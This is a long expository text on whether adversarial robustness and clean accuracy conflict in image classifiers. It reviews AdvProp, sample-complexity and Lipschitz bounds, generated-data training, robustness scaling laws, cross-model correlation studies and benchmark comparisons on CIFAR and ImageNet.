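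Training on adversarial examples can raise accuracy on the original task. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) suspected that it usually lowers accuracy because altered and unaltered pictures have different statistics. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale values using the average and spread of the current batch. If a batch contains both kinds of picture, the rescaling suits neither. Their method, AdvProp, normalises each kind separately but uses nearly all the same other parameters for both. After training, it discards the normalisation for altered pictures.

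| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, shared normalisation | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

These are accuracies on clean ImageNet images. The accuracy of a still larger network, EfficientNet-B8, rose from 84.8% to 85.5%, a record at the time for a model trained without extra data. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that a re-implementation improved ResNet-50 by 0.8 points, twice the original gain.

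Separate normalisation explains the gain for the ResNets but makes little difference for EfficientNet-B7, which gained 0.6 points from training on altered pictures even with shared normalisation. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the stronger network and to their smaller alterations, which changed each pixel by at most 4 levels, compared with 16 in earlier work. They also trained on a mixture of altered and unaltered pictures. When they trained the smaller EfficientNet-B3 on altered pictures alone, its clean accuracy fell from 81.7% to 78.2%.

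AdvProp improved some other parts of reliability by more than it improved clean accuracy. EfficientNet-B7's accuracy on natural photographs chosen to be hard for classifiers rose from 37.7% to 44.7%, and its error score on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged pictures fell from 59.4 to 52.9. But Xie and colleagues did not report its accuracy under adversarial attack, so there is no evidence that the most accurate model was also adversarially robust. AdvProp shows that a technique from robustness research can improve capability, but it does not show that one model can have the full benefits of both.

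### Hard training pictures

Some of the conflict between robustness and accuracy comes from particular training images. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network got them wrong during training. They then trained networks adversarially with and without the hardest or easiest 10,000.

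| Training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Including the hardest pictures thus raised clean accuracy by about 2.5 points and lowered robust accuracy by about 1.6. Lee and colleagues also trained networks on the hardest 10,000 pictures alone and on the easiest 10,000 alone. With ordinary training, clean accuracy was almost the same for both sets, at 77.6% for the hardest and 78.5% for the easiest. With adversarial training, the hardest pictures gave only 19.9% clean and 8.7% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% and 39.6% for the easiest.

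They concluded that hard pictures contain mostly non-robust features, so an adversarially trained network can fit them only by memorising them. In another test, such a network withstood attacks on up to 100% of the hardest 5,000 pictures when they were in its training set, but on none when they were not. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a theoretical model, where learning an additional feature always lowers clean training error but can raise robust training error if the network has not learned the feature cleanly.

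Lee and colleagues also tried keeping the hard pictures but softening their labels, so that the network was no longer trained to put all its probability on one answer. This raised robust accuracy about as much as removing the pictures did, and clean accuracy fell only marginally. This small change to the training recovered most of the 2.5-point loss, so at least part of that loss came from how the network was trained on the hard pictures.

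## Whether more data and larger models remove the cost

Developers have raised clean accuracy partly by using more data and larger networks. If reliability and capability need the same advances, more data and larger networks should also raise robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that on one artificial task, robustness lowers clean accuracy however much data the network is trained on. Other theorems describe tasks where an accurate and robust classifier exists, but training fails to find it because there are too few examples or parameters. If photographs resemble those tasks, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as datasets and networks grow.

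### How many examples robust learning needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two bell-shaped classes with d features. The classes have opposite means on each feature, typically of size 1, and the noise has a standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4). One labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% clean error. For 1% robust error under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, a sufficient number of examples is about

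ε²√d

With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, no learning algorithm does much better than guessing. For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore needs about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, ignoring the logarithm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55.

Suppose d is 10,000, every mean is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. The simplest classifier uses its one training example, multiplied by the label, as its weights. Each weight is then the ideal value, +1 or −1, plus noise about five times as large. On a new input, the ideal parts add up to about 10,000 and the noise mostly cancels, so clean accuracy is above 99.99%. But an attacker can shift every feature against the sign of its weight, and those shifts add up even when the weights are mostly noise. With a budget of 0.5, they move the total by about 20,000, and robust accuracy is close to zero. Averaging ten examples reduces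 the noise in the weights, so the same attack moves the total by only about 7,500 and robust accuracy exceeds 99%.

The result depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that are always exactly +1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer value undoes any small attack, and needs no more examples than ordinary learning. Handwritten digits are mostly black or white, which may be why adversarial training lowers accuracy so little on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified 87% of clean test pictures correctly. It withstood attacks on nearly all its training pictures but only 47% of the test pictures, much like the TRADES network of Yang and colleagues.

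Robust learning may require more examples even when the classes do not overlap. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) proves that if the gap between two classes is barely wide enough for the allowed perturbation, learning a robust linear classifier can take about d times as many examples as learning an accurate one, where d is the number of input dimensions. If the gap is much wider than the perturbation requires, the factor of d disappears.

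*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a far more extreme case. For a training set of 50,000 examples, the task has 23 features. The first 22 are +1 or −1 at random, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. The last feature is tiny, but its sign always matches the label, so a classifier that uses this sign is 100% accurate. If an attacker sets that feature to zero, the label can only be determined from the other 22. These have about 4.2 million possible combinations, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. On average over such functions, any learning algorithm has less than 51% robust accuracy, although a perfectly robust classifier exists.

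CIFAR-10 has similar weak features. When Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the pictures vary most, leaving about 2% of the variation, an ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy. They also used parts of CIFAR-10 to train networks with a mathematical guarantee of robustness. With computation held constant, each doubling of the training data raised guaranteed robust accuracy by about 5 points for an ℓ2 budget of 0.14. Adding computation without new data helped much less.

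### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a similar result about model size. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in a model's output and the change in its input. A model with a small L is smooth, so a small perturbation cannot move its output far. For a model with p parameters that fits n examples with d features each, they proved that, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the noise,

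L ≥ √(nd / p)

A model needs roughly n parameters to fit n training examples. With that many, its Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the output can change when the input changes slightly, is at least about √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. Lowering L to about 1 takes nd parameters, or d times as many. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million.

The proof first bounds the probability that a single smooth function fits random labels of +1 and −1. In high dimensions, the function's outputs cluster tightly around their average, so they can rarely be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others. The probability that the function fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L².

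The theorem assumes that the parameters are not astronomically large, that the labels contain some randomness, and that the model fits the training data better than this randomness should allow. The bound may therefore not apply to a model that stops training earlier. The theorem also assumes isoperimetry, the concentration property that the sphere theorem relies on. Measurements on CIFAR-10 found little concentration at the usual perturbation budget, although Bubeck and Sellke also allow data made up of several concentrated clusters. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption, and the lower bound weakens to √(n/p), which does not depend on d. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) notes that assuming isoperimetry improves on this general bound only for functions whose L is below roughly √d.

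Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with Mądry's experiments on MNIST, in what they called a highly speculative discussion. They replaced the number of pixels with an estimate of how many ways digits really vary, between 15 and 150, which gave a required size of 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy had jumped at about 200,000 parameters and was still rising at 3 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gave 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the largest robustly trained networks had at most about a billion. Even if the law holds for photographs, it means only that large networks are necessary for this kind of robustness, not that they are sufficient.

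### How correct data can raise ordinary error

Raghunathan and colleagues showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that adding altered pictures to the training data can raise a model's error on unaltered pictures, even if every label is correct and a perfect model exists.

Suppose the right answer is the sum of the first and third of three features, so the ideal weights are 1, 0 and 1. The only training example has features (0, 0, 1) and the answer 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and the training method picks the smallest. A second example is then added, with features (1, 1, 0) and the correct answer 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples give the first two features a weight of 0.5 each, although the second is irrelevant. If the second feature has ten times the variance of the first, its incorrect weight causes large errors on new data.

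| Training method | Weights | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| First example only | 0, 0, 1 | 1.00 |
| Both examples | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 2.75 |
| Both examples and unlabelled inputs | 0.91, 0.09, 1 | 0.09 |

The last row uses robust self-training, in which an ordinary model first labels many unlabelled inputs. The final model must fit both examples while staying as close as possible to the ordinary model's answers on those inputs. The second feature varies so much across those inputs that a wrong weight on it would change the answers a lot, so the method puts most of the weight on the first feature.

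Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model. Its robust error also equals its clean error. The proof assumes that attacks never change the right answer.

Raghunathan and colleagues also found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 caused a smaller loss of accuracy as they added labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues had seen the opposite trend, in which adversarial training raised accuracy on small training sets but lowered it on larger ones. Both trends can occur in a theoretical model that Raghunathan's team cites. When the allowed perturbations are small, the loss first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to nothing, but when they are large, the loss is permanent.

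### Unlabelled and generated pictures

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tried robust self-training on photographs. They collected 500,000 unlabelled pictures similar to those in CIFAR-10, had an ordinary network label them, and trained a second network with TRADES on both sets. Compared with TRADES on the original pictures alone, clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7% and robust accuracy from 55.4% to 62.5%. Using true labels instead of a network's guesses for 531,000 extra pictures of house numbers from SVHN added at most 1 point. Carmon and colleagues also proved that, for the two bell-shaped classes, all the additional examples that robustness requires can be unlabelled.

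A network trained on the 500,000 extra pictures without adversarial training had 96.4% clean accuracy and no robustness. Raghunathan and colleagues combined the extra pictures with the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues and got 91.8% clean and 58.5% robust accuracy. The fairest baseline is the ordinary network trained on the same pictures, and the clean accuracy is 4.6 points below that. It is 3.4 points below that of an ordinary network trained without the extra pictures. They also found that training against attacks that rotate and shift a picture raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and that adding unlabelled pictures raised it to 95.8%.

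Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced the collected pictures with artificial ones. They generated them with a diffusion model, a network that produces pictures by gradually removing noise, trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures. An ordinary classifier labelled these pictures. A network trained with them reached 66.1% robust accuracy. The best earlier networks had reached 57.1% without outside data and 65.9% with it. Even very blurry pictures, drawn from a bell curve fitted to each class, raised a smaller network's robust accuracy by 0.9 points.

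Generated pictures add no information about the world beyond what was in the original 50,000 pictures and the generator's design. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to every method of learning from a fixed set of examples, including methods that also train a generator. The gain therefore suggests that earlier networks were still some way short of the limit of what can be learned from 50,000 pictures, partly because of how they were trained.

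*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) kept almost the same training procedure but used a newer diffusion model. Its pictures match the statistics of real ones more closely, though a person can't see the difference. A network trained with one million of the new pictures was about as robust as one of the same design trained with 100 million of the old ones, and its clean accuracy was 3.6 points higher. With 50 million pictures and a larger network, clean accuracy reached 93.25% and robust accuracy 70.69%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was 11.7 points higher than that of the previous best network trained without outside data, and robust accuracy was 8.0 points higher. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, clean accuracy was 95.5%, slightly above the 95.2% of Mądry's ordinary network.

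In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) went further, training their network on 300 million different generated pictures and using some of them more than once.

| CIFAR-10, budget of 8 levels | Extra pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 collected | 89.7% | 62.5% |
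| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The first two robust accuracies come from attacks weaker than AutoAttack, so the true progress is somewhat greater than the table shows. Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy at every step except from Carmon's network to Gowal's.

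The amount of computation rose too. For the networks they studied, Bartoldson and colleagues found that adversarial training takes about

7,822 × N × D

arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of pictures shown during training, counting repeats. Each training step costs about nine times as much as an ordinary one, mostly because of the ten-step attack. Carmon's team used a fairly small network, with about 37 million parameters. The best networks of Gowal's and Wang's teams had 267 million and saw about 100 million pictures, which comes to roughly 2 × 10²⁰ operations each if the formula applies to both. Wang's team therefore gained 4.5 points of both clean and robust accuracy with about the same computation, from better pictures. The best network of Bartoldson's team had 366 million parameters and saw 500 million pictures, for about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations.

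### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson's team also trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated pictures, and fitted a formula to the results. If the generated pictures were statistically perfect, the loss would be

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

The first term falls as the network grows and the second as it sees more pictures. The third never falls. A second fit converts loss into robust accuracy:

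robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

With unlimited parameters and images, only the formula's constant of 0.48 remains, and robust accuracy levels off at 89.8%. Images from the best generator used in the paper raise the constant to about 0.56, which lowers the limit to about 84%. For the paper's best network, the formula predicts about 73.6%, and the measured accuracy was 73.7%.

The best division between N and D follows from minimising the loss for a fixed amount of computation. It gives these requirements:

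| Robust accuracy | Operations with perfect pictures | Operations with the best generator in the study |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2 × 10²⁰ | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 80% | 6 × 10²¹ | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| 85% | 3 × 10²⁴ | out of reach |
| 88% | 1 × 10²⁸ | out of reach |

Each halving of the remaining distance to the limit takes about 370 times as much computation. Reaching 80% on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels with the generator in the study would take about 170 times as much computation as training Llama 7B, a language model from 2023, which took about 4 × 10²² operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching roughly human performance would take 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

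These are long extrapolations from two-digit constants, and they cover one family of networks and one training method. The team also fitted a second formula with a constant of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which by the same conversion would put the limit at about 87%. Better methods would change the constants, as better images already have. The table therefore estimates what continuing with the same methods would require, and is of little use for predicting what a new method could do.

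### Attacked pictures that also fool people

To find out why robust accuracy might level off, three members of Bartoldson's team labelled the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled the best network. On average, they were right on 64%. Assuming they would label the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the scaling law's limit of 89.8%.

The team classed 727 of the pictures as invalid because too few labellers could recognise the original object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label. One altered picture of a horse, for example, looks like a dog. Tramèr and colleagues had not reported such failures at a budget of 8 levels. An attack must make more meaningful changes to fool a more robust network, and Bartoldson's team cites earlier evidence that the resulting pictures also fool people more often.

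Invalid pictures account for 28% of the best network's errors under attack. Without them, its robust accuracy would be 79.5% and people's estimated accuracy would be 96.5%, so most of the remaining gap between networks and people is not due to invalid pictures.

The two estimates of about 90% may agree partly by luck. The study tested only three people, and they also mislabelled some of the unaltered pictures, so the attack did not cause all their errors. The attack was designed to fool the network, so the study does not show how well people would label pictures altered to fool people.

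The team's early results suggest that the weaker attacks used in training can produce invalid pictures as well. If so, adversarial training trains the network on some wrong labels, which might explain a little of the loss of accuracy.

### ImageNet and results since 2024

The loss of clean accuracy is larger on ImageNet. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) puts it at about 10 points for vision transformers, which are transformers adapted to images. A network with 26 million parameters reached 72.3% clean accuracy and 41.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. Swin-B, a larger network from a public collection of robust models, reached 75.1% and 47.4%.

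*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 image models that had no adversarial training and learned from between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. On pictures with noise, blur and similar damage, a milder test than adversarial attacks, the lowest failure rate was 9.6%, for a model trained on 142 million pictures. Four models trained on 22 billion had rates between 16.7% and 37.5%. The models also differ in size and design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of data, but the largest collections did not produce the best result.

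Progress on the standard CIFAR benchmarks has slowed. In April 2026, the 2024 network from Bartoldson's team still ranked first on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, and the 2023 network from Wang's team still ranked first for CIFAR-100.

### The price of robustness and the price of accuracy

The accuracy loss from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 has shrunk, but by how much depends on the comparison. Mądry's adversarially trained network was 7.9 points less accurate than an otherwise identical network with ordinary training. The best robust network is now only 1.5 points behind that same ordinary network, but it was trained on hundreds of millions of extra images. It is 2.7 points behind the ordinary network trained on 500,000 extra images, and 5.8 points behind the best clean accuracy on record, 99.5%. Most of the original gap therefore remains when robust networks are compared with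 the best ordinary ones. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding gap is about 21 points.

The amount of computation differs far more. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) describes an ordinary network that reaches 94% clean accuracy in a few seconds on one A100 chip. The chip can do at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the training takes no more than about 10¹⁵ operations. The best robust network took over a million times as many to reach almost the same clean accuracy, and an attack still fools it on about a quarter of the test pictures. Most of the difference comes from the larger network and the far greater number of pictures used in training, and only a small part comes from each training step needing nine times as much computation.

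Robust training could come to need less computation. In 2011, the best CIFAR-10 network had 80.5% clean accuracy and used 26 times as much computation as the method that now reaches 94% in seconds, so better methods account for all of that improvement. Robust training has improved this way at least once, when Wang's team switched to a better generator.

These results support the claim that progress on capability helps make AI reliable. More pictures, larger networks, accurate classifiers to supply labels and better image generators all raised robust accuracy, and researchers had developed most of these for other purposes. But the gains required adversarial training, since the same extra pictures gave an ordinarily trained network no robustness. The evidence that progress on reliability helps capability is much weaker, because none of the robust networks came close to the best clean accuracy.

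## Comparisons across models that already exist

Researchers can also take many existing models and check whether the more accurate ones are more robust. These comparisons have produced opposite results, partly because they used different kinds of models and different attacks.

### Opposite answers from similar studies

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, studied 9,360 CIFAR-10 networks that a program had designed. They trained each network for only ten passes through 25,000 pictures, using a one-step attack to alter half the pictures in every batch. When they tested the networks against a one-step attack with the standard budget of 8 levels, those with higher clean accuracy were much more accurate, while the number of parameters mattered little. The team suggested that larger networks had looked more robust in earlier studies because they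 were also more accurate.

High clean accuracy did not guarantee robustness, since accuracy under attack varied by 22 points among the networks with more than 85% clean accuracy. In another search, the team trained the candidates against PGD. The best design, enlarged and fully trained, matched the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network under PGD (50.1% against 50.0%) and had higher clean accuracy (93.2% against 87.3%).

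A year later, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, concluded that more accurate models are generally less robust. They tested 18 well-known ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet (56.9% accurate) to NASNet (82.7%). For each picture that a model classified correctly, they searched for the smallest change that would make it output a randomly chosen wrong label. Their ℓ∞ attack took many small steps, much like PGD. To six of the models they fitted the formula

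distance = 0.029 × ln(1 − accuracy) + 0.062

where colour values run from 0 to 1. At 60% accuracy, ln(0.4) is −0.916 and the distance is 0.035, or about 9 colour levels. At 80%, ln(0.2) is −1.609 and the distance is 0.015, or about 4 levels. Raising accuracy from 60% to 80% therefore reduces the distance by 57%. The team also fitted formulas for other measures, which give different reductions:

| Measure of robustness | Reduction from 60% to 80% accuracy |
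|---|---|
| ℓ∞ distance | 57% |
| ℓ∞ distance, only pictures that all 18 models got right | 65% |
| ℓ2 distance, with a different attack | 70% |
| CLEVER, an estimate of the smallest harmful change that needs no attack | 38% |

The downward slope of these formulas is weak evidence, because it follows from how the team chose the six models. It chose those on the "Pareto frontier", meaning that no other model beat them on both accuracy and robustness. If one of these models is more accurate than another, it can't also be more robust, so any formula fitted to them slopes downwards.

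The remaining models fit the pattern less well. A small network, MobileNet-0.50-160, was only 59.1% accurate but among the most vulnerable. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, deeper networks had slightly higher ℓ∞ robustness, and the deeper ResNets were also more accurate. Still, AlexNet was the most robust of the 18 models, and only one model was less accurate. The ℓ∞ formula can't hold for much more accurate classifiers, because it gives a distance of zero at 88% accuracy, and the best ImageNet model now reaches 91%.

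*Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) had reached the opposite conclusion with eight ordinary ImageNet models. Four of the designs, AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, were also in Su's study. On 10,000 pictures that all eight models classified correctly, it generally took larger changes to cause errors in the more accurate models. For one picture of a tiger shark, it took a change of 1 level to cause an error in VGG-16 and 9 levels in the more accurate ResNet-152.

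Differences between the attacks probably explain part of this conflict. Rozsa and colleagues computed a direction once and moved the picture along it until the label changed, while Su's team recomputed the direction at every step. Searching along one straight line can miss closer errors in other directions, so it may overstate how robust a model is. If it does so more for accurate networks than for less accurate ones, both sets of measurements could be right. The teams also looked for different errors, since Su's attack had to produce one particular label and Rozsa's only had to change the label.

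### How the mix of models changes the sign

Even with the same attack, the correlation depends on which models are in the comparison. The figures below are invented:

| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary | 94% | 0% |
| B | Ordinary | 95% | 0% |
| C | Ordinary | 96% | 0% |
| D | Adversarial | 84% | 44% |
| E | Adversarial | 87% | 50% |
| F | Adversarial | 90% | 56% |

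Among the adversarially trained models (D, E and F), clean and robust accuracy rise together, with a correlation of +1. Across all six models the correlation is −0.85, because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy while greatly raising robust accuracy. The correlation is undefined among the ordinary models, which all have zero robust accuracy. Whether accuracy and robustness appear to go together or to conflict therefore depends on which models are compared.

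Real models can show a similar pattern. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* reports results for four network designs on a 100-class version of ImageNet. The table compares ordinary training with adversarial training at the smallest budget, with both tested at that same budget.

| Design | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: attacked | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: attacked |
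|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.0% | 45.9% | 79.3% | 73.6% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 80.5% | 51.4% | 80.2% | 74.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 83.3% | 57.5% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| VGG-16 | 82.5% | 41.4% | 80.0% | 74.6% |

In results from *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), the correlation between clean and robust accuracy is above 0.99 across the four adversarially trained networks, but about −0.06 across all eight networks. The second correlation is close to zero rather than strongly negative because the adversarial training was mild enough that it reduced clean accuracy only slightly.

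Two teams have studied a much larger set of 6,466 network designs on CIFAR-10. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, attacked an ordinarily trained version of each design. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, trained the same designs adversarially and compared the two sets of results using rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the networks in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

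| Training | Attack, with a budget of 8 levels | Rank correlation with clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | One step | 0.989 |
| Adversarial | PGD | 0.985 |
| Ordinary | One step | 0.891 |
| Ordinary | PGD | 0.322 |

The designs are the same in every row, so the differences must come from the training and the attack. Ordinary networks usually have little or no accuracy under a multi-step attack with this budget, so their ranking probably depends on small differences between very low scores. This helps explain Cubuk's result, because all of Cubuk's networks had some adversarial training and faced only a one-step attack.

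Wu and colleagues also found that a design's clean accuracy after ordinary training predicts its robust accuracy after adversarial training, with a rank correlation of 0.970. This supports the progress version of the same-problem claim from capability to reliability, because a designer who looks only for accuracy will tend to find designs that are also good for robustness, provided that someone then trains them adversarially. When the team used a search program to pick designs by clean accuracy, the chosen designs averaged 47.8% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 48.1% when the program picked them by robust accuracy.

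However, the rankings by accuracy and by robustness agree best among the weaker designs and less well among the better ones. A very high correlation across thousands of designs may therefore arise mostly because poor designs do badly on both measures. It is weaker evidence about whether improving an already good classifier will make it more robust.

### How the budget and the measure matter

The size of the perturbation budget can also reverse a comparison. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) note in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* that two earlier benchmarks gave conflicting results on whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, the older standard design for images. They attribute the conflict to different budgets and recommend plotting accuracy over a range of budgets instead of reporting it at one.

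Cubuk and colleagues had seen such a reversal with ImageNet models. Under a one-step attack limited to changes of only 0.2 levels, the ordinary NASNet lost less accuracy than two adversarially trained networks. Training on one-step attacks had protected those networks against larger changes but hardly against smaller ones. In Su's study, where the attack had to find the smallest change that produced a chosen label, NASNet was among the most vulnerable models.

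Small attack budgets are useful for comparing ordinary models, because larger ones reduce the robust accuracy of nearly all of them to zero. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, ran AutoAttack on 118 models with budgets of a quarter, a half and one colour level. They compared robust accuracy with scores on 106 tests, including tests of how closely a model resembles human or animal vision. Average scores on tests of practical performance, such as recognising low-contrast pictures, explained up to 27% of the variation in robust accuracy. This relationship was statistically significant at the two smaller budgets but not at the largest. For tests of human-like behaviour, the correlations mostly fell as the budget grew, and many were negative at the two larger budgets.

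Any agreement between clean and robust accuracy is partly a result of arithmetic. Comparing attack success rates avoids this problem. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used AutoAttack to test four adversarially trained ImageNet models on the same 1,000 pictures. The table gives each model's robust accuracy and attack success rate, with the success rate calculated from the other two columns.

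| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 40.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 33.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 23.7% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 21.8% |

The more accurate models also resist attacks better, so the positive relationship does not come only from how robust accuracy is calculated. But the two best models are more than four times the size of the smallest, and ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule. Better design, more parameters or longer training could have raised accuracy both with and without attacks.

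### The accuracy cost in 186 robust models

Robust models can all be less accurate than ordinary ones even if robustness and accuracy are positively correlated among them. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* measures the difference in accuracy for 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard. It compares each model's clean accuracy with several references, including the best ordinary model on record and an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

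| Benchmark | Robust models | Cost against the best ordinary model | Cost against a matched design | Exact matches only | Ten most robust, against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

No robust model equals the best ordinary model on any of the four benchmarks, and none beats its matched reference by more than 0.4 points. Among robust CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ budget, MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, comes closest to the best ordinary model, at 4.3 points behind.

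On every benchmark, the ten most robust models lose less accuracy than the average robust model. Among robust models, the more robust ones therefore tend to be more accurate, as in the invented example. Progress over time probably explains some of this, since later models often improved on both measures. The average clean accuracy of new robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024.

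The matched comparisons isolate the effect of adversarial training better than the others, but many are approximate. Bunzel found a reference for 184 models, but 94 of these references are for a related design, not the same one. No accuracy has been published for an ordinary version of WideResNet-70-16, a common choice for the most robust models, so Bunzel used the 95.34% of the smaller WideResNet-40-8. A full-sized ordinary version might do better, in which case adversarial training loses more accuracy than the comparison shows. Many ImageNet references come from models trained with their original recipes. Better recipes now exist, so these comparisons could also understate the loss.

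Bunzel also calculated the best ordinary accuracy without extra training data, to allow a fairer comparison with robust models trained only on the standard pictures. But on all four benchmarks it equals the best accuracy with extra data allowed. Bunzel attributes the ImageNet figure, 91.0%, to CoCa, which its developers call an image-text foundation model. Developers normally train such models on very large collections of captioned pictures, so the "no extra data" label is probably wrong. Bunzel took the labels from a public leaderboard and warns that they may be unreliable, but the matched comparisons don't depend on them.

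The newest robust model in the collection dates from 2024, so the averages cover research from 2018 to 2024 and may not reflect later improvements.

### Larger models and visible changes

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image models with changes that people can easily see. They shifted colours, laid geometric patterns over pictures, added objects, and used existing collections of damaged pictures and artistic images. The changes could be any size, but the researchers did not use any model's inner workings to find its weak points. The results therefore show how the models perform on unusual pictures more than how they perform in the worst case.

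When they considered data and size separately, ten times as many training pictures went with an attack success rate 3.2 points lower, and ten times as many parameters with one 13.4 points lower. But the larger models had generally learned from more pictures, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two. Fitting both together gave

success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 × log₁₀(pictures) − 12.53 × log₁₀(parameters)

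The benefit of ten times more pictures shrinks from 3.2 points in the separate fit to about 0.5 in the joint fit, while the benefit of size hardly changes. Over the whole range of training sets, from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures, the separate fit predicts a reduction of 13.5 points and the joint fit about 2.

The models differ in other ways too, so these figures cannot show what would happen if a developer changed only one of the two. The best model, DINOv2-G, had an average success rate of 10.3% and had learned from only 142 million pictures, as had the best model on damaged pictures alone. The study gives some support to the progress version, because scaling up models is a standard way to make them more capable, but that support does not extend to deliberate attacks on a particular model.

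### How people compare

Zimmerli and colleagues also compared five models with six people on pictures from ten easily distinguished classes. Each person labelled 25 pictures at each of four levels of difficulty, set by a geometric pattern that was absent at the easiest level and grew more opaque at the harder ones. People's average accuracy stayed above 93% at every level. At the hardest level, even the best models mislabelled about 13% of the pictures that people labelled correctly.

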